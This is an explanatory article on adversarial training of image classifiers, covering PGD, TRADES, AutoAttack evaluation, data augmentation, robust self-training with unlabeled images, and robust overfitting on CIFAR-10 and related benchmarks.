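# Data augmentation and generated data in adversarial training

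## Adversarial training, robust accuracy and image augmentation

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers and other machine-learning models to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters the input to cause an error. At each training step, an algorithm replaces every image with a slightly altered copy, chosen to be as hard as possible for the current network to classify, and the network learns from the copy. The resulting classifiers resist such alterations far better than ordinary ones, but they do so much better on their training images than on new images. Since 2019, many researchers have tried to close that gap by adding real images to the training set, transforming the images they had, or sampling new ones from a generative model.

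### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

A classifier gives an image one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly classifies an image x as a cat. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as another valid image within a distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a class other than "cat". The perturbation limit ε is the largest change an attacker may make.

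The meaning of ε depends on how distance is measured. A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction. A red value of 100, for example, can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A shift of 8 levels is about 3% of the full range, which a person will hardly notice.

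The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the usual limit is 128/255, or about 0.5. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Within this limit, an attacker could change one value by half its range, or every value by a little over 2 levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how badly the prediction for an image x misses its correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this objective:

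$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ within the limit that makes the loss largest. The outer minimum is the training, which finds the parameters that make this worst-case loss smallest on average over the distribution D of all images the classifier might receive. Since D is unknown, in practice training uses the average over the training set.

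Nor can anyone compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss here. The attack begins at a random δ within the limit and repeats one step:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(k)},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

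The gradient ∇L has one entry for each of the 3,072 values, which is positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. Each value moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then replaces the result with the nearest perturbation within the limit, which under ℓ∞ means clipping each value. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark described below, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of 2 levels each, with a limit of 8. If a value is already 7 levels above the original, a positive gradient entry moves it to 9 and clipping returns it to 8, while a negative entry moves it to 5, which needs no clipping. Under ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the limit.

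Once the attack ends, training updates the network's parameters as usual, but on x + δ instead of x. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks meet neither condition, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. Adversarial training takes more computing time because every step of the attack needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

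Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images a network classifies correctly. For the larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, clean accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classified correctly under attack, was 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps.

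Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this exchange explicit. They split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts: images it gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but which lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted perturbation can push them across. Their training loss, TRADES, has one term for each part:

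$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and D measures how far two such lists differ, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes predictions that change under attack, and the weight β sets how much that penalty counts. (The original paper writes 1/λ for β.)

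When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 5 on a small network, robust accuracy against 20-step PGD rose from 44.68% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.01% to 81.72%. The tradeoff got worse as β increased. Going from 4 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 0.39 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 points. They also noticed that the second term contains no label. Unlabeled images can therefore contribute to it, which became important in later work.

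### The benchmark and the networks

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so one percentage point of accuracy is 100 test images. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes, with only 500 training images in each. Small images suit this research because the attack multiplies the computation needed for training.

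The classifiers are mostly Wide ResNets. A residual network (ResNet) is built from blocks that each add a correction to their input, and a wide one has more channels per layer. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, ten times the standard width and about 36 million parameters, while WRN-70-16, named in the same way, has about 267 million parameters. Mądry and colleagues found that a larger network reached a lower adversarial loss, and that a very small one trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image.

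### Measuring robust accuracy

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Computing that share exactly is intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound because a stronger attack may cause more errors, and a weak attack makes the model seem more robust than it is.

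Plain PGD is a weaker attack than many people had assumed. Croce and Hein traced its failures to its fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss plateaus however many steps the attack takes. When a network assigns almost all probability to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. A defender can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant, which doesn't change its predictions or make it more robust.

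Their remedy, AutoAttack, is an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its step size whenever progress stalls and then restarts from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that multiplying the scores has no effect;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error;
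- Square Attack, which changes the image by random search and needs no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points. One defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Adversarial training held up much better. The model of Mądry and colleagues went from 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%. Still, losses of about 3 points are as large as many of the improvements that later papers report.

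AutoAttack became the standard test through RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) limits perturbations to 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on the CIFAR data sets. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random behaviour, or an optimization loop inside the prediction, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making a model more robust. A separate column shows the result of any other attack that yields a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack. Another column marks entries trained on extra data, which Croce and colleagues consider a clear advantage. An early entry trained partly on synthetic images did not carry that mark, though a note disclosed the images. The leaderboard ranks only robust models. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary classifiers and still finds a substantial gap in clean accuracy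 between the two groups.

Two other measurements appear often in this literature. PGD-40, which is PGD with 40 steps, takes little enough compute to run repeatedly during training, and researchers use it to draw training curves and choose which checkpoint to keep. Several DeepMind papers use AA+MT as their final test. It combines AutoAttack's two PGD-style attacks, run with more restarts, and a multi-targeted attack that tries the wrong classes one at a time.

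*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports robust accuracy for the same models under different attacks, and the results show why these numbers cannot be mixed. Against only the first attack in AutoAttack, a WRN-28-10 trained with a newer recipe scored 61.01%, and an older, much larger WRN-70-16 scored 59.39%. Against all four attacks, they scored 57.61% and 57.20%. The smaller network's lead fell from 1.62 points to 0.41, so the first attack alone would have exaggerated it about fourfold. Under AA+MT the models scored 57.50% and 57.14%, within about a tenth of a point of their AutoAttack results. That is close enough for a rough comparison between papers, but not when the models differ by only a tenth of a point.

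Scores labelled "AutoAttack" need checking, because they may come from a reduced version of the test. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) applied three of the four attacks to a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

### What augmentation does to an image

Data augmentation means training on altered versions of the available images. Four methods come up often in this research. The settings below are Rebuffi and colleagues' defaults for CIFAR-10.

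| Method | Change to the image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | Adds 4 pixels on every side, then cuts out a random 32×32 window, usually with random left–right flips | Unchanged |
| Cutout | Covers a 16×16 square at a random position with the data set's mean colour | Unchanged |
| mixup | Blends two images, value by value, in proportions w and 1 − w | Blends the two labels in the same proportions |
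| CutMix | Pastes a rectangular patch of one image into another | Weights each label by the area its image occupies |

If CutMix pastes a 16×16 patch of a dog into a 32×32 picture of a cat, the patch covers a quarter of the image, so the label becomes three-quarters cat and one-quarter dog. The patch size varies at random. mixup also draws its proportion w at random, and with the default setting most draws fall close to 0 or 1, so the typical blend looks much like one of the two original images.

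Pad-and-crop is the default, and papers that report "no augmentation" often mean pad-and-crop alone. Mądry and colleagues already trained with random crops and flips.

In adversarial training, the program first augments the images by cropping, covering or mixing them, then runs PGD on the result and updates the network on the perturbed images. Rebuffi and colleagues also tried the reverse order and found it significantly worse, because pasting a patch over a finished perturbation destroys part of it, so the network trains against a weaker attack. At test time, the program attacks the images without augmenting them.

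### The gap between training images and new ones

Even mild augmentation makes a large difference to robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 without augmentation and measured 42.27% robust accuracy under AA+MT. With pad-and-crop, which shifts the image by at most 4 pixels, the same network reached 53.66%, a gain of more than 11 points.

A gain of that size from so small a change suggests that the network fits its training images too closely. Further evidence is that, late in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while falling on the test images, a pattern known as robust overfitting. The optimization does make the network robust on the images it trains on. Why does so little of that robustness carry over to new images, and can more images, or different ones, fix the problem?

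One possible answer is that 50,000 images are too few. Separating neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating single images, and such a boundary may take more examples to learn. In that case, more real photographs from the same source should help most. Crops and patches should help less because they add no new objects, and the value of generated images would depend on what the generator can supply beyond the images it learned from. The other possibility is that the images already contain enough information but the training procedure uses it poorly. A better procedure might then recover much of the loss without new photographs.

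## 2018–2019: the case that robustness needs more data, and the first gains from unlabeled images

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) were the first to examine in detail whether CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for robustness. Their adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under PGD, but its robust accuracy on the test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. Clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the gap was specific to robustness. To see whether a shortage of data could cause such a gap, they analyzed a problem simple enough that one can calculate how many examples it needs.

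### A model with two Gaussian classes

Each example in the model is a list of d numbers. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and their examples scatter around opposite means, θ and −θ:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),\qquad \|\theta\|_2=\sqrt{d}$$

The entries of z are independent Gaussian noise, and σ sets its size. Since θ has length √d, its entries are typically about 1 in size. The learner doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from n labeled examples. The obvious way is to flip the sign of the examples from class −1 and take the average:

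$$w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The classifier then predicts +1 if the score w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 entries. If every entry of θ is 1 and σ is 4.83, a single example is a poor copy of θ, because the noise in each entry is almost five times the signal. Used as w, it still classifies about 99% of new examples correctly. For a new example of class +1, the signal adds about 1 to the score in each entry, or about 3,072 in total. The noise adds positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about 1,320. The score drops below zero only if the noise is more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average, which happens about 1% of the time.

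An attacker who may change each entry by up to ε prevents this cancellation by lowering the entries of x where w is positive and raising them where w is negative. Every change lowers the score, and the total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute values in w. Most of w is noise, so most of the drop comes from noise that was harmless on clean examples. At ε = 1/4, the attack removes about 3,020 of the average score of 3,072.

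Averaging more examples makes w less noisy, which weakens the attack. For the same σ and ε, the arithmetic gives:

| Labeled examples | Average score | Removed by the attack | Standard deviation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 3,024 | 1,321 | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 3,072 | 2,182 | 953 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 5 | 3,072 | 1,463 | 638 | over 99.9% | 99% |

A classifier that gives every example the same label would have 50% robust accuracy, so the single example provides almost no information about robustness.

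The √d in the number of examples needed for robustness comes from the noise. When one example serves as w, the signal in the score is d and the standard deviation is roughly σ²√d. Their ratio is √d/σ², so one example is still enough for clean accuracy as d grows, provided σ² grows no faster than √d. With n examples, the attack removes roughly 0.8·ε·d·σ/√n from the score, which stays below d only if n exceeds about 0.64·ε²σ². If σ² is proportional to √d, n must grow like ε²√d. Quadrupling the dimension then roughly doubles the number of examples the robust classifier needs, while the ordinary classifier still needs only one.

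Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d examples is enough for this averaging classifier. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error of every algorithm is close to one half. Their proof treats θ as random. After a few noisy examples, the best estimate of each entry of θ is still close to zero. If all the entries of that estimate are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract it from examples of class +1 and add it to examples of class −1. A learner that has seen only those few examples then cannot tell the two classes apart and can do no better than guess.

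These theorems describe how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many CIFAR-10 requires. At d = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, the explicit sufficient condition is 222 examples, at a noise level so low that one example already satisfies a more detailed bound in the same paper. The impossibility result is weaker still, since with σ = d^(1/4) it rules out learning from a single example only when d reaches almost 4 million. The fivefold difference in the table better describes the model at this size, though real photographs aren't Gaussian clouds around two points.

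Not every data distribution has this gap. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples whose entries are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to the nearer of the two values removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only a single example to become robust. Handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust on them. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

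Schmidt and colleagues' results on natural images are consistent with the Gaussian model but don't prove that it applies. When they trained on growing subsets of SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographed house-number digits, clean accuracy levelled off with significantly fewer images than robust accuracy. They noted that their lower bound might be avoided if real images contain less noise than the model assumes, or if a learning algorithm has built-in assumptions that suit those images.

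### Why the extra examples need no labels

If robustness needs more examples, labeling them is the main expense. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed that in the Gaussian model the additional examples don't need labels. The one-example classifier in the table performs very poorly under attack but is right 99% of the time on clean examples, so it can be used to label new clean examples.

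This is self-training. A first classifier, learned from the labeled examples, assigns a pseudo-label ỹ to each of ñ unlabeled examples, and a second classifier averages the pseudo-labeled examples:

$$w'=\frac{\tilde y_1\tilde x_1+\dots+\tilde y_{\tilde n}\tilde x_{\tilde n}}{\tilde n}=\gamma\,\theta+\text{averaged noise}$$

A correct pseudo-label contributes θ to the sum and a wrong one contributes −θ, so γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. It is 0.98 if 99% are correct, and still 1/3 if only two thirds are. Wrong labels shorten the estimate of θ but don't change its direction, and only the direction matters for a classifier that uses only the sign of a score. The averaged noise goes to zero as ñ grows.

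Carmon and colleagues made the model slightly more general, so that clean accuracy requires n₀ labeled examples instead of one. Their theorem guarantees an expected robust error of at most 0.1% from n₀ labeled examples and

$$\tilde n \;\ge\; 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$$

unlabeled ones, provided the dimension is large enough. For training with labels alone, the corresponding guarantee has 4 in place of 288. Self-training may thus need up to 72 times as many examples by this bound, but that factor stays fixed as the dimension grows, and the number of labels stays at n₀. All of the extra data that robustness demands in this model can be unlabeled.

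Irrelevant examples make self-training less efficient. If only a fraction α of the unlabeled set belongs to either class and the rest is pure noise, the required total grows by a factor of 1/α². If half of the examples are relevant, the learner needs four times as many unlabeled examples in total, and therefore twice as many relevant ones.

The argument applies to photographs only if an ordinary network can label them accurately, as it can on CIFAR-10. Self-training had been modestly useful for raising clean accuracy, where the classifier that supplies the labels makes the same errors that the training is meant to correct. It is better suited to robustness, because the labels come from a network that is already accurate on clean images and fails only under attack.

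### Robust self-training on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues turned the theory into a procedure called robust self-training.

1. They trained a WRN-28-10 on the CIFAR-10 training set in the ordinary way, with no attack. Its clean accuracy was 96.0%.
2. They selected 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32 images gathered by entering keywords into search engines. CIFAR-10 is itself a hand-labeled subset of this collection.
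3. The network from step 1 assigned each selected image a pseudo-label.
4. They trained a new WRN-28-10 on both sets with the TRADES loss, using β = 6, a limit of 8/255 and 10 PGD steps.

Selecting the images took most of the work, because few of the 79 million tiny images show any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Carmon and colleagues trained a separate network to recognize those ten classes plus an eleventh, "non-CIFAR-10". The examples for the eleventh class were a million random images whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10. The network separated CIFAR-10 images from the others with 93.8% accuracy. Carmon and colleagues then discarded every image within an ℓ2 distance of 2000/255 of a CIFAR-10 test image, to keep near-copies of the test set out of training. From the remaining 66 million images, they took the 50,000 that the network assigned most confidently to each class. They estimated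 that between 90 and 95% of the selected images were relevant, but many of the "frogs" and "deer" were neither.

In step 4, half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images, so the original share (the fraction of each batch drawn from the original training set) was 50%. Because the new set was ten times larger, each original image appeared ten times as often as each pseudo-labeled one.

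The comparison below uses PGD with 40 steps and 5 restarts, tuned against the self-trained network.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unlabeled images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, published network | none | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| TRADES, retrained WRN-28-10 with early stopping | none | 54.1% | 84.5% |
| TRADES, unlabeled images in the penalty only | 500,000 | 56.5% | 83.2% |
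| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 62.5% | 89.7% |
| Ordinary self-training, no attack | 500,000 | 0% | 96.4% |

Carmon and colleagues saw robust overfitting when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so for a fair baseline they used early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. They saw no robust overfitting when they added the unlabeled images. Self-training beat the early-stopped network of the same size by 8.4 points in robust accuracy and 5.2 points in clean accuracy, so the extra data improved two measures that usually trade off against each other.

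The absolute figures are probably too high, because they predate AutoAttack, which later lowered the published TRADES model's robust accuracy by about 3 points. But a weak attack is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Carmon and colleagues also trained networks with random noise instead of PGD and computed certified accuracy, which has a statistical guarantee against every attack within the limit. The unlabeled images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% for ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255.

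The last row of the table is the best evidence that robustness in particular needs more data. In ordinary training, the same 500,000 images, a tenfold increase in data, raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 96.0% to 96.4%. They helped robust classifiers much more, as the Gaussian model would suggest.

Zhang and colleagues observed that the TRADES penalty contains no label, so unlabeled images can be added to it without pseudo-labels. The third row shows that training this way loses most of the gain. Carmon and colleagues suggest that accurate, fixed labels give the network a direct signal. Without them, it has to rely on its own predictions, which never become as accurate as a standard classifier's. They also tried transforming the original images instead of adding new ones. Cutout raised robust accuracy from 47.5%, the baseline without early stopping, to 51.2%. AutoAugment, which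 applies a learned set of image transformations, left it at 47.4%. Early stopping alone gave higher robust accuracy than either.

SVHN allowed a cleaner test of how much labels matter, because its 531,000 "extra" training images have labels that the experimenters could hide. Under PGD with a limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the 73,000 core images, 86.0% after adding the extra images with pseudo-labels, and 86.4% after adding them with their true labels. Almost the entire gain was therefore possible without the true labels. SVHN is a favourable case, though, because the extra digits are easier than the test digits and only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

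### How many images, and how relevant

On CIFAR-10, adding 100,000 unlabeled images gave about half the gain of adding 500,000, so returns diminished quickly. Carmon and colleagues caution against inferring a general law from these results. They used the same adversarial training settings for every amount of data, and with 40,000 unlabeled images the network did worse than the baseline without any, probably because those settings didn't suit such a small set. A larger network or longer training might also have increased the gain from the additional images.

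To test whether relevance matters, they replaced part of the 500,000 images with random ones from the collection and trained a smaller network. The gain grew with the share of relevant images. It was negligible when all the images were random, clearly visible when 50% were relevant, and close to its full size at 80%. Random images did not push robust accuracy below the baseline, so imperfect selection reduces the benefit but does no further harm in adversarial training.

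Robust self-training needed surprisingly few labels. With 8,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and the other 42,000 treated as unlabeled, it beat the published TRADES network, which had used all 50,000 labels. With 2,000 labels, it came within about 2 points of TRADES. These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the network that selected the 500,000 images was trained on all 50,000 labels.

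### Three parallel proposals

Three other groups published the same basic idea in 2019. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) is the closest to robust self-training. It also analyzes the Gaussian model and uses images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Carmon and colleagues train the network to match the pseudo-label on the clean image and to keep its prediction stable under attack. The best version by Uesato and colleagues uses a stricter loss that also trains the network to match the pseudo-label on the attacked image. The final results were similar. Under the same 20-step PGD attack, a very deep network by Uesato and colleagues was 1.1 points more robust than the WRN-28-10 of Carmon and colleagues, and a smaller one was 1 point less robust, with clean accuracy about 3 points lower. The two groups also used different networks, batch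 sizes and selection methods, so the comparison can't show which loss is better.

Uesato and colleagues focused more on the case where labels are scarce. Adding unlabeled images to 4,000 labeled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, over 95% of the gain that the same number of labeled images would have given. In a controlled study, they also found that the method still works when some pseudo-labels are wrong. This agrees with the Gaussian calculation, in which label errors shrink the signal but don't change its direction.

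Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, based a similar method on a theorem that, much like TRADES, splits the expected robust error into an accuracy part that depends on labels and a stability part that doesn't. Their algorithm treats the current network's predictions as true labels and updates them at every step, instead of using a fixed set of pseudo-labels. Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, replaced the single pseudo-label with a soft label that spreads weight over several classes according to the adversarial loss of each.

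Both groups created their unlabeled data by hiding labels within the benchmarks, and Zhai and colleagues also tried adding the test images without their labels. These experiments show that a network can use unlabeled images, but they added no photographs from outside the benchmarks, and neither method improved on the best published robustness. The two groups that took images from outside CIFAR-10 did improve on it. Labels mattered little in all four papers, but the record results depended on having more images.

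### Models in which more data hurts

Theorists soon found settings where more data has the opposite effect. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that a larger training set can widen the difference between robust and standard classifiers, both in a Gaussian model and in one with binary entries. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) examines how well the robust classifier performs on unperturbed test data. More training data improves performance when the attacker is weak and worsens it when the attacker is strong. At intermediate strengths, the test loss falls, rises and falls again as the training set grows.

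A linear classifier shows how more data can lower clean accuracy. Suppose ε is larger than the distance between a class mean and zero in some entry. The attacker can then reverse what that entry indicates, so a classifier trained for robustness should give it no weight. With few examples, the classifier may overestimate the distance and keep the entry, which helps on clean data because the entry carries information about the class. With more examples, the estimate improves and the classifier drops the entry. If this happens in most entries, clean accuracy falls toward chance even though training is optimizing its objective correctly.

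So the harm concerns accuracy on clean data and requires an attacker strong enough to erase much of the difference between the classes. A limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 doesn't seem large enough for that, since people still recognize the perturbed images easily. In experiments, more data narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust training. For a WRN-28-10, the gap fell from 11.5 points on the original images to 6.7 with the 500,000 unlabeled ones. On SVHN, it fell from 1.9 points with the core set to 0.7 with all the labeled data. The theorems do show that more data doesn't always help, and they could become relevant at much larger perturbation limits.

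In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) offer a reason for the improvement. They applied robust self-training to a regression problem and found that it lowered both the clean and the robust error of robust training. The pseudo-labels train the robust model to match the standard model's predictions on many more inputs, so it recovers clean accuracy that it would otherwise lose, while the robust loss still penalizes unstable predictions.

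### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The source of these images, 80 Million Tiny Images, was withdrawn in 2020. Its creators had copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and used a program to download the images that search engines returned for each, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. Nobody had screened the nouns, and a study by Abeba Birhane, then a PhD student in Dublin, found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits her work with the withdrawal. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the same racial slur and that the collection included pornographic pictures taken without consent.

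Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, who had built the collection, took it offline, apologized, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), they said they had not tried to clean it because the collection was too large and its images too small for people to check reliably by eye.

Discarding the offensive labels would not have solved the problem for robustness research, because the objections covered the images too, and Carmon and colleagues had already ignored the keywords when choosing their 500,000 images. They had also found that the collection held few other relevant images, and that each further batch would match the CIFAR-10 classes less well. Anyone who wanted more training images now had to find another source, such as a generative model, or get more out of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

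## 2020: robust overfitting and the failure of Cutout and mixup

Stopping training sooner was one way to get more out of the 50,000 training images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, dropped to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Just after the first drop, the network correctly classified 56.8% of the test images under 10-step PGD, its highest robust accuracy. By the end of training, its robust accuracy had fallen to 48.6%.

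Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so anyone watching only that number would have noticed nothing wrong. In ordinary training, people usually train for as long as they can, because test performance tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training images perfectly. Rice and colleagues gave robust overfitting its name and found it on every dataset they tried:

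| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
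| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

The rows for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, are the least reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training two published networks, whose accuracy fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch, and their paper gives conflicting values for the ℓ2 limit.

Robust accuracy still declined under schedules that lowered the learning rate gradually, and on SVHN the decline began before the first drop in the rate, so the sudden drop is not the cause. The gradual schedules gave smoother curves but lower peaks. A network twice as wide had a higher peak, 58.2%, but still lost 7 points by the end, so network size is not the cause either. With TRADES, which changes the loss, robust accuracy also fell, from 55.0% to 49.4%.

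### Early stopping as the baseline

Early stopping recovers nearly all of the lost robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of a smaller network, a ResNet-18. That checkpoint reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint during training. A small held-out set was enough to find a near-best checkpoint without using the test images.

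This cast doubt on several years of reported progress. The published TRADES result, 56.6% against 20-step PGD, came from an early checkpoint. Under the same attack, a network of the same size with ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all recent improvements on PGD training. A new method could appear to gain 8 points only because the baseline had trained for too long. From then on, a proposed remedy had to beat an early-stopped network.

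Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, thought this conclusion went slightly too far. They stopped both methods early and tested them under AA+MT, a stronger attack. TRADES reached 51.91%, about one point more than ordinary adversarial training, which averaged 50.80% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Ordinary adversarial training nearly closed the gap, reaching 51.81%, when the limit on the attacker's changes was a fifth larger in training than in the test.

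### Cutout and mixup

Data augmentation is a standard remedy for overfitting, so Rice and colleagues tried it on the ResNet-18. They varied the side of Cutout's square from 2 to 20 pixels and found that 14 worked best, with the square covering about a fifth of the image. For mixup, they varied α, which controls how evenly the method blends two images, from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that 1.4 worked best. At 0.2, most blends are close to one of the two originals. At 1, all proportions are equally likely, and above 1, roughly even blends become more common.

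| Training | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training | Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.3% | 53.1% (checkpoint chosen on held-out images) | 81.8% |
| Cutout, side 14 | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.6% |
| mixup, α = 1.4 | 53.7% | 50.9% | 81.0% |
| 500,000 pseudo-labeled images | 59.8% | 52.9% | 82.8% |

A remedy can reduce the late decline in robust accuracy, raise the peak, or do both. Cutout and mixup reduced the decline. With Cutout, robust accuracy fell only 2.1 points from its peak. With mixup, it fluctuated but tended to improve until the end of training, so the 2.8-point gap between its best and final values is largely noise. For comparison, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) reports a separate experiment in which the robust accuracy of a network of the same type, trained without Cutout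 or mixup, fell from 52.79% to 44.44% under 20-step PGD.

Neither method meaningfully raised peak robust accuracy. Cutout exactly matched early stopping. Mixup's 0.4-point lead amounts to 40 test images, and Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint on the test set. This favors a fluctuating curve, whose highest point is partly luck. Without early stopping, both methods ended about 2 points below the early-stopped network, and mixup also lowered clean accuracy, which averaged 76.7% over its last five epochs. Either augmentation would therefore help someone who trains to the end, but would add almost no robustness if training already stops at the right time.

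Penalizing large parameters, another classical remedy, did no better. The best checkpoint reached 51.4% with an ℓ1 penalty and 53.6% with an ℓ2 penalty.

### The exception: unlabeled images

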